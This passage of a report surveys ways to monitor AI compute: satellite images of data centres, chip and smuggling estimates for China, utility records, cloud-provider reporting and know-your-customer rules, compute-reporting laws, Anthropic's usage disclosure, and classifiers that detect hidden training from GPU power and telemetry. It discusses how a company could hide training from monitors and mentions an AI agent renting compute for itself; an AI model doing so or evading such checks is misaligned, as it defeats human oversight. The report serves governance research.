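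FAS concludes that satellite images are generally better for tracking construction than operation. Construction changes a large area over many months, whereas a finished data centre looks much the same from month to month, and cars outside show only that staff are probably there. Old images are often free, but a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds may hide the site when it is taken.

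According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. FAS agrees that the images cannot show the chips, but argues that they can be used to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

The objection is right about chip types, which Epoch AI mostly takes from other records. It is less convincing about chip numbers, at least for large sites with visible cooling, where errors are usually well under a factor of two. Heim and Pilz have a strong point about power consumption, because cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, not how much it is using. Capacity estimates can also be imprecise. For Colossus 1, FAS gives a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW from Epoch AI's calculations, compared with the published figure of 300 MW.

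Satellite images can show some signs that a data centre is operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears on the cooling fans. Spinning fans leave these smears because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. On 5 March 2026 there was vapour over some of the towers at Building 1 but none at Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By 12 May the fans at Building 4 were turning and cars were parked outside. The images therefore narrow Building 4's start to a period of about ten weeks, but they don't show how many of the chips inside were in use.

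A series of thermal images might show a data centre filling up with working chips or falling idle, because the heat that leaves it closely follows the electricity it uses. FAS suggests looking for heat from roofs and walls, chillers and substations, and points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that the company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026. Its resolution of up to 3.5 metres is fine enough to distinguish neighbouring large buildings, but not the small fans on a chiller.

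Measuring a data centre's heat from orbit is so far only a suggestion for future research, and FAS reports no test of it on a data centre. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has begun operating, which suggests that the method works at close range. From orbit, an analyst would also have to allow for sunshine, wind and the surrounding temperature. Training and inference both produce heat, so a hotter roof would indicate more activity but not which kind.

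### Chip sales and ownership

Other records cover chips and sites that are missing from the images, though they have gaps of their own.

| Record | Coverage | Typical delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Most AI chips worldwide | About a quarter, with later corrections | Where the chips are and whether they are running |
| Customs records | Chips and servers that cross borders | Months | Smuggled or wrongly declared goods |
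| Supercomputer lists | A minority of large clusters | Until the owner or a journalist publishes details | Secret and unannounced clusters |
| Counts of cloud regions | Places where public clouds rent out AI chips | Short, if providers keep their lists current | The number of chips, and all private clusters |
| Utility and grid records | Sites with a grid connection, where the utility publishes | Often months ahead of operation | Power generated on site |

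Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the main designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, have delivered. These companies rarely publish exact sales, so for Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI starts from revenue and divides it among the different chips. Most of the estimates' 90% intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipment totals, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium.

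A delivered chip may still be in a warehouse or an unfinished building, and the ledger doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired. Both problems inflate its estimate of the compute in service, though Epoch AI expects retirements to make little difference for now because so much of the world's stock is less than two years old. Leaving out smaller manufacturers lowers the estimate.

Revisions to the ledgers can be large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records one change to the model for Google's chips that raised their estimated compute by 36%, mainly because Google had apparently moved to more advanced chips faster than the analysts had assumed. The estimated number of chips rose by only about 5%. In April 2026, Epoch AI also found that it had been counting Oracle's Nvidia chips twice in its separate ledger of chip owners, which had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents,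 or 5%. That is two-thirds of Colossus 2, and anyone comparing monthly totals could mistake the correction for a real drop in compute.

The chip ownership data and the satellite estimates are partly dependent on each other. Epoch AI uses chip ownership to infer what is inside a data centre, but its ownership figures for xAI, and in part those for Amazon, come from its analysis of those companies' data centres. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates a site. Even so, agreement between the two databases about xAI provides little independent confirmation.

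Neither ledger shows where a chip is. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a data explorer that estimates this by combining customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

### Counting China's chips

China is a good test of these methods because some of its chips arrive illegally and it uses others without importing them at all. ChinaTalk added up every source it could identify and reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million:

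| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million that ChinaTalk takes as the world total. This is close to the 10% that Epoch AI found in customs and production data, though the two counts aren't fully independent because ChinaTalk took many of its chip figures from Epoch AI. Including remote use raises China's share to about 14%, but that use wouldn't appear on a map of data centres in China.

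The next day, Nick Corvino published a second estimate in ChinaTalk that started from demand. He worked out how much computing China's chatbots, video generators, recommendation systems and other AI services would need, added a training cluster, and arrived at a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. He then assumed that only 20% of the country's chips were working at any given moment, which brought the total to 2.8 million. This was close to the first estimate, although the two writers had not shared their numbers beforehand. But Corvino considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. He also says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

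Smuggling is the most uncertain part of the count of chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and scales the total up for undiscovered cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each probably handles. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

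The interval is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that 25% is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two of the known cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed came under suspicion because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found about 86,000. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

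Because there are so few large smuggling cases, news of one can shift the whole estimate. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro case became public. Such news can also come long after the chips have arrived. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the US Commerce Department's hold on Supermicro's shipments to a front company and the indictment that made the case public.

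Customs records can also show signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. Sellers' advertisements are weaker evidence. CNAS (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the report calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

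None of these methods shows where the smuggled chips went. Putting 15% of the median estimate in one building would match the example cluster. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can easily use smuggled chips in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them, but calls the question open.

Satellite images can reveal some data centers. For its November 2026 report on Horinger, Epoch AI calculated the site's cooling capacity from its equipment in the usual way, then compared the result with the capacities of the substation and backup generators. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article about the report, the cooling capacity was 286 MW, the substation's was 304 MW and the backup generators' was 230 MW. Three of the four densely cooled buildings were operating. Epoch AI estimated that they held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips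 and 8,000 older ones.

The finding that received the most attention was that Horinger had just 7% as much compute as Colossus 2. That figure soon dropped to about 5.5%, because Epoch AI's entry for Colossus 2 rose from 1,112,000 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, along with a 300 MW increase in its IT power. Horinger is also not the largest site in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 8% of Colossus 2, for another campus in Inner Mongolia. The chips there "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

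Estimates of Horinger's future capacity are less certain. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. This assumes that a building still under construction will have room for 100,000 of a particular Huawei chip and that 76% of that room will be in use, which is the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone. ChinaTalk also cautions that Chinese chips may not deliver the performance on their data sheets, which would make all the H100-equivalent figures in this part of the count too high.

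### Supercomputer lists and cloud regions

Before satellite images were widely used, researchers mostly compiled lists of AI clusters from owners' disclosures and press reports. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, but its dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the performance of all AI supercomputers. Epoch AI's list of over 500 clusters continues this work. Such lists can include clusters too small to recognise in satellite images. However, Epoch AI says it relies mainly on public disclosures and media reports, so its list is likely to miss clusters that their owners keep secret.

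Researchers at the OECD and the University of Oxford have counted cloud regions instead. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft sells under a single place name, and providers state publicly which types of chip customers can rent in each. The count is useful for comparing countries because it shows where a local company could rent advanced chips without sending its data abroad. It is too coarse for early warning, because a region with a few hundred H100s counts the same as one with 100,000, and private sites such as Colossus 2 are left out.

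### Electricity records

Utilities often know about a data centre's plans before there is much to photograph. In July 2024, the utility Memphis Light, Gas and Water published a satellite image of the Colossus 1 site that marked an 8 MW substation and the location of a future 150 MW one. In May 2025 it announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150 MW, which the utility expected to supply that autumn. FAS used these records to check its reading of the images. It had inferred that a third substation could also supply about 150 MW because it was about as large as the second, and the utility's announcement supported this.

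The utility's figures covered only the power it supplied. xAI also had gas turbines on the site during those months, so the utility's records alone would have understated the power available to the chips. Generator permits can provide the missing information. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators and any gas turbines, and the application often lists their number and capacity. Epoch AI could once treat backup capacity as a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but it now warns that backup capacity at the largest AI sites is increasingly far below the peak.

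Electricity meter readings would be more informative still, because they measure use. Epoch AI estimates that data centres draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, with the rest lost to idle time and maintenance. A site that rose from 60% to 90% and stayed there for two months would be worth a closer look, even if its buildings hadn't changed. Utilities have these readings but don't normally publish them for individual customers. Regional and national totals are public, but they combine AI with all other computing. The Electric Power Research Institute, which FAS cites, estimates that data centres use 4–5% of American electricity today and will use 9–17% by 2030. The gap between the low and high estimates for 2030 is larger than the electricity use of hundreds of ordinary AI clusters.

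### What governments know

A government could demand many of the figures that outside researchers have to infer. China, at least, sets targets for national computing capacity and publishes totals. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a state programme that aimed for 300 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second) in 2025, measured in 32-bit arithmetic, and reports a count of 633 large data centres in 2023.

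A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. The number format isn't given in the comment, so the figure could equal about 800,000 H100s (if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic) or about 1.6 million (if 16-bit). The higher number would be fairly close to ChinaTalk's count of the chips inside China. Producing a national total like this requires some system for collecting data, but the total doesn't show whether officials can see individual sites or how current their information is.

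It is also unclear how much the American government knows. ChinaTalk hopes the government has a better estimate in secret and argues that nobody should have to rely on this much guesswork. The newsletter asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

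## Reports from cloud providers and AI developers

Cloud providers already hold much of the information that outside researchers try to infer, because they need it to bill customers and keep their machines running. Cloud companies own virtually all of the compute that the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so their records would cover most of what those two developers do. Google and Meta have large data centres of their own, so much of what they reported would be about their own computing.

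### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what a cloud provider could tell a regulator without looking at its customers' code or data. They studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with commercial providers. They concluded that a provider can probably work out what kind of large job a customer is running and how much compute the job uses, mostly from records the provider already keeps.

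| Data | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Hardware reserved and hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic in the cluster | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some did | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
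| Code, training data and settings | No | Providers can't normally see it |

Billing records are the coarsest source of information about compute use. The provider knows which chips a customer had and for how long, sometimes to the second, and has to guess only their utilisation. Heim and colleagues call the result a theoretical compute budget. It sets an upper limit on the size of any one job, but the customer might have used the same compute for one training run, several smaller ones or a chatbot.

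A provider can also use the budget to decide which customers to examine more closely. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. That looks too high, because the usual formula gives about 38,000 for 16-bit arithmetic and 19,000 for 8-bit. A provider that checked only customers with at least 60,000 H100s would therefore miss some that could reach 10^26 FLOP in that time.

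Readings from the whole cluster help narrow down what the chips are being used for. Machines that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job, and traffic leaving the cluster may show that machines elsewhere are working on it too. Power use shows that the chips are busy, but it isn't proportional to the amount of arithmetic they do.

Counters on each chip record how many instructions it has executed, so the provider can measure utilisation. This measurement would remove most of the uncertainty about how much training the example cluster could do in 90 days.

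A regulator would need a developer's code and data to learn, for example, whether the developer had trained a model on genetic sequences or had actually run a particular safety test. Cloud providers promise not to look at this material. Heim and colleagues don't want them to, and instead suggest confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip runs the job and certifies certain facts about it. The customer could then prove one fact and keep the rest private. Nvidia's H100 has the necessary hardware, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in commercial use.

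### Know your customer

A usage record has limited value if the account is in a shell company's name. Know-your-customer rules address this problem in banking by requiring banks to verify who their clients are. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute. At the time, American cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips. One stated aim of the scheme was to warn of sudden advances in AI.

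The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, convert them to FLOP and begin the checks before the customer reached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models at the time, and reviewing it regularly.

A customer near the threshold would have to supply its registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it). The provider would check these against government registries. The provider would also record what the customer wanted the compute for, whether the customer was subletting any of it, and whether it granted the customer access. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, such as activity typical of training by a customer that had said it would only run a finished model.

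The provider would keep most of this information but tell the government about customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. These might include companies on the Entity List (a US trade blacklist), companies with unclear funding and companies with strong links to a country of concern. Another possible trigger is a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models. This would be useful for early warning because the order comes before the training, but it could also prompt reports rather often. Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every 6 to 12 months, so an ordinary new flagship model might prompt one.

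Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, since training and large-scale inference both need a lot of chips. A customer could also divide a project among several providers and stay below the threshold at each, much as bank customers have split up cash transactions to avoid a $10,000 reporting rule. Providers could catch this by comparing records, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share, and Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. Heim and colleagues add that providers should record the speed of a customer's cluster as well as its running total of compute, so that a developer that trained for a month at each of three providers would still stand out.

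In a footnote, Egan and Heim suggest that identity checks should also stop an AI agent from renting compute for itself. But the checks apply only to very large customers. A rented server with eight H100s running at 35% utilisation would need more than 50 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### What the law requires

The United States nearly had a regular reporting system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and safety-test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The example cluster would run at about twice that speed in 8-bit arithmetic but just below it in 16-bit.

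The order also required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have made providers, and their resellers abroad, verify the identity of every foreign customer. Critics said this would invade privacy and hurt American cloud companies without doing much about cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues objected that the rules would have left providers with no duty to check American developers, who reported on themselves.

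A second rule, proposed in September 2024, would have required developers and cluster owners to report every quarter and to include their plans for the next six months. The plans were the part most like an early-warning system, because the government could have learned about a 90-day training run before it began. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before either proposal became final. The United States has since used export licensing to control some remote access to chips, but licensing doesn't replace the general reports on training.

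The European Union has a compute-reporting duty in force. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers plan their compute in advance, so they can know this before training ends. The example cluster passes 10^25 FLOP after about 40 hours, so even a developer that counted the two weeks from that point would have to notify the Commission by around day 16, with 74 days of training left.

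The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must also record each model's training compute and training time, and the Commission can demand these records. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that it didn't need to notify the Commission of a model it used only for its own research, even though such a model might be one that an early-warning system should detect.

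California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but they don't have to report how much compute they used.

Heim and colleagues mention a European energy rule that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic, among other things. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so the rule covers sites with as few as 400 of these chips.

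| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Frequency | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | Quarterly, with six months of plans | Never final under the order, which Trump revoked |
| EU AI Act | Developers | 10^25 FLOP | Once per model, within two weeks | In force |
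| California's SB 53 | Developers | 10^26 operations brings a developer under the law | No compute report | In force |
| EU energy rule | Data-centre owners | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Yearly | In force |

The European notification happens only once per model. It can add to a monitor's list of declared training runs, but it wouldn't show that the developer had doubled the size of the cluster halfway through or moved chips from serving customers to research. The energy reports are made every year, but a yearly total would hide a three-month training run. None of the rules in the table gives a regulator a continuous record of who is using AI compute and for what.

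A reporting duty can also exist for years without producing many reports. Egan and Heim write that American regulators failed to enforce bank reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. The Commission gained the power to fine AI developers under the Act only four months ago.

### Anthropic's week in July

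Developers can publish usage data before any law requires it. In September 2026, Anthropic released a usage breakdown that is the closest thing to a developer's own usage dashboard, though it covered only the week of 13 to 20 July. Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

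According to Infobae, the 6% of research compute used for safety covers alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out how it works inside) and evaluation. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

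Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, and 6% of that is about $360 million. This rough figure assumes that the July week was typical and that the two categories match, though they probably don't match exactly.

The percentage would be a poor alarm by itself. Suppose a company has 100 research chips, uses 6 of them for safety work, and then adds 50 for a new training run. The safety share drops from 6% to 4%, although the company hasn't cut any safety work. The share would also have dropped to 4% if the company had instead moved two of the six safety chips to other work, and a reader who saw only the percentage couldn't tell which had happened.

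The figures were Anthropic's own count. In the post that introduced them, Anthropic said it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures like these. METR's October assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how the company divided its compute. Anthropic also warned in the post that the numbers would probably shift if companies agreed to slow down together.

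OpenAI has published figures for pretraining loss, but they don't show how the company divides its chips. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai had to publish detailed spending figures when they went public in January 2026. For Anthropic's 2025 costs, Epoch AI relied on press reports that imply $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference. Inference would then be about 40% of the total, which fits reasonably well with the 44% ceiling that Tom's Hardware later calculated from Anthropic's filing for the first half of 2025.

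Financial accounts record dollars rather than chip-hours, and the amount of compute a dollar buys depends on the chip and the contract. Business Today notes that developers also have no standard method for producing figures like Anthropic's.

### Audited reports every two weeks

Two months after Anthropic's post, researchers writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a more demanding version in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). They argued that outside auditors should confirm both that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. An auditor who checked only the first could approve a report that was accurate but left out half the company's chips.

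*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an AI company might log its compute use. The company would record the chip type, time window and GPU-hours of every job. For research jobs, the log would also include the owner's name, pointers to the code and data, and the identity of any AI agent that started the job. For customers' queries, it would include an account key, the model, the number of tokens (word-pieces) and whether the company later trained on the results.

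AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories. Dean and Larsen give an example in which research that makes AI more capable takes 64% of compute, serving customers 19%, checking for misuse 4% and other research 4%. Another 2% goes to customer queries that the company later trains on, and 7% is idle. Other research is about 6% of all research compute, the same share that Anthropic reported for safety, but only 4% of the example company's total compute.

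The idle category includes spare machines and new racks that aren't yet in service. A company that wanted to hide a training run might report the chips it was using as idle. Power readings could help expose this, since an idle chip should draw far less than full power.

The definition of safety work could change the results substantially. Anthropic's 6% figure excluded work that helped capabilities and safety equally, but Dean and Larsen would exclude any work that helped capabilities at all, so the figure could well be lower under their definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also think it is better to classify too much as capability work than too little. They point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work. Their more complicated definition lets companies keep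 using compute for safety and for customers, but it gives auditors more borderline cases to settle.

The company would publish its percentages every two weeks, together with the auditor's unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be selected, so that outsiders could judge some of the classifications. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports under SB 53, as part of a company's safety framework, and later move them into financial filings or another channel with heavier penalties for false statements.

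Dean and Larsen don't think basic logging and auditing would withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. This is an estimate for a future system, and they write in the blog version that they are not very confident in any particular detail (Larsen and Dean, 2026). An error of 6% could still matter. If it means 6% of a company's compute, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them, which at 35% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in four weeks.

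### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies have reasons to keep usage data secret. A rival that saw research compute jump in one fortnight could guess that a large training run had begun and plan its own release around it. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing the company's loss figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but he judged the need for shared safety measures to be more important.

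The usual reply is that the public can have rough percentages while an auditor sees the details. In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material, so readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust. For early warning, though, a monitor most needs to know when a large training run starts, which is also what a rival would most like to know. A confidential report to a regulator could inform the monitor while keeping that information from rivals better than a public dashboard could.

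Customer privacy is a limited obstacle as long as the reports cover only chip-hours and power. Heim and colleagues note that only a few companies run jobs large enough to matter, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect people rather than companies. Providers could publish anonymous totals, keep the detailed records themselves and hand them over only when the law required it. Replacing customers' names with pseudonyms would protect privacy much less, because a detail such as 200,000 GPUs in Memphis would be enough to identify the customer.

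Foreign customers also worry that a government might use safety reports for spying. Heim and colleagues point to a Chinese law that requires companies to help with intelligence work, and to US surveillance orders that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. They suggest that an American provider could send reports on an allied country's companies to that country's government, which would then share some of the information with the US government. This would protect customers better but add a step before a warning reached anyone in the United States.

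The cost of compliance could be modest if the rules stay narrow. Egan and Heim cite as a caution the estimated $40.7 billion that banks and other financial firms spent on complying with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022. But banks have to check millions of customers, whereas the proposed threshold would have covered only a handful of AI models in 2023. Egan and Heim put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million, so a customer of that size could afford some compliance work. The total cost would rise as training runs grow and more customers cross a fixed threshold each year, and it would rise faster if regulators had to lower the threshold to keep covering capable models.

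The hardest objection to answer is that the companies report on themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with close financial ties have an unusually strong incentive to agree on a false report, and that when they are the same company, no second party can contradict it. They recommend spot checks, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and a registry of chip sales that an inspector could compare with a provider's declared stock. If providers needed licences, the regulator could also penalise them by revoking those licences.

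SpaceX and Anthropic, by contrast, share a site but compete with each other, so SpaceX has little reason to help Anthropic hide a training run. But the records SpaceX would need to report honestly on Anthropic could also show SpaceX when its competitor was training and on how many chips.

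## Telling training from other work by chip measurements

A regulator that doubted a company's usage report would want to check it against measurements from the chips. Cloud providers promise not to look at customers' code and data, so researchers have tried to recognise training by its physical effects, such as a chip's power draw and how it changes from moment to moment.

### Why training leaves a different trace

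In each training step, a chip runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), works out how each of the model's numbers contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the numbers (the optimiser update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The optimiser update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, and the chip's power dips briefly while this happens. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the update is the most distinctive feature of training. Training needs memory for intermediate results as well as for the model, so memory use tends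 to climb at the start of a job and then level off.

Chips that train one model together have to combine their results after every step. They all calculate, then exchange data, and both power use and network traffic rise and fall with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the length of the cycle at roughly one second, with power dropping by about 30% during each exchange.

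Inference is less regular than training because the serving software adds and removes customers' requests at every step. Reading a prompt (prefill) keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but generating the answer one word-piece at a time (decode) leaves them waiting for data from memory much of the time. Non-AI jobs such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining vary even more in how they load a chip, and some repeat as regularly as training does.

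A snapshot of chip measurements is often not enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari looked for hard cases by testing 286 configurations on an H100 that involved no training. In 101 of them, the chip did about as much arithmetic for each byte it fetched from memory as it does in training. The classifier therefore has to use changes in the measurements over time.

To build a classifier, researchers run jobs they know to be training, inference or something else, cut the recordings into short windows and describe each window with numbers such as its average power and how strongly the power pattern repeats. Software uses these labelled examples to build a random forest, which is a collection of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, and the trees vote on how to classify each new window. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees and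 166 numbers per window. The version they would deploy first separates AI jobs from other jobs, then separates training from other AI work. The second step ignores absolute levels of power and memory so that the classifier doesn't just memorise particular chips and models.

### Nine readings, once a second

Nvidia's software library NVML already provides readings from the company's chips. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's link to the rest of the server.

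The tests covered nine GPU models from four hardware generations, from the RTX 4050 laptop chip to the B200, with at most eight GPUs in one server. The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle chips. The training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters.

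To measure accuracy, they divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had served as the test set. With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work as training. It did almost as well with five-second windows.

All the windows from one run stayed in the same group, so the classifier was never tested on a recording it had partly trained on. It could still have trained on another run of the same job, which makes the test easier. When Rahman and Tajdari instead held out one kind of ordinary job at a time, average accuracy was 97.6%. They also trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, and it scored above 99% whichever model they left out.

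The paper presents 98.2% as the result for an operator acting in good faith, but elsewhere describes it as the result for the whole collection of runs. The second description fits better, because the figure is based on 1,396 runs and only 983 of the 1,404 runs in the collection were ordinary jobs. It must therefore include at least 413 runs in which the researchers had disguised training. For undisguised jobs, they report 100% accuracy on new runs when the training data covered all nine GPU models, so 98.2% may be slightly too low for a cooperative operator running familiar jobs. But more than 60% of the runs were training, and if training jobs were rare, the same error rates would make a much larger share of the alarms false.

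The readings seem accurate when nobody interferes with them. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by an RTX 5080 in a desktop computer with readings from a smart plug at the wall. Across 13 ordinary workloads, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall.

The main practical advantage of this method is that reading the nine values does not measurably slow the job down. WAVE, a method that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, uses a much more detailed profiling tool that Nvidia built for debugging. Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a job that normally takes one day would take 13 to 54 days. An operator could use such a tool for spot checks, but hardly for continuous monitoring. WAVE's accuracy of 87–93% isn't comparable with the nine-value method's 98.2%, because WAVE was used for a different task, telling families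 of inference jobs apart.

### Measuring from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, so their measurements did not depend on the chip's own reports. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models, each doing inference and three forms of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Sampling 256 times more slowly made little difference to accuracy, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

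The researchers chose job settings so that each training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. Steps in a very large training run can last longer, so a five-second recording might not always capture a complete update at a real site.

A monitor can instead learn only the workloads the operator has declared and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. All the AI jobs used one small model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson inserted bursts of training, from five seconds to four minutes long, into a day of declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that counted towards the result, usually within about three seconds.

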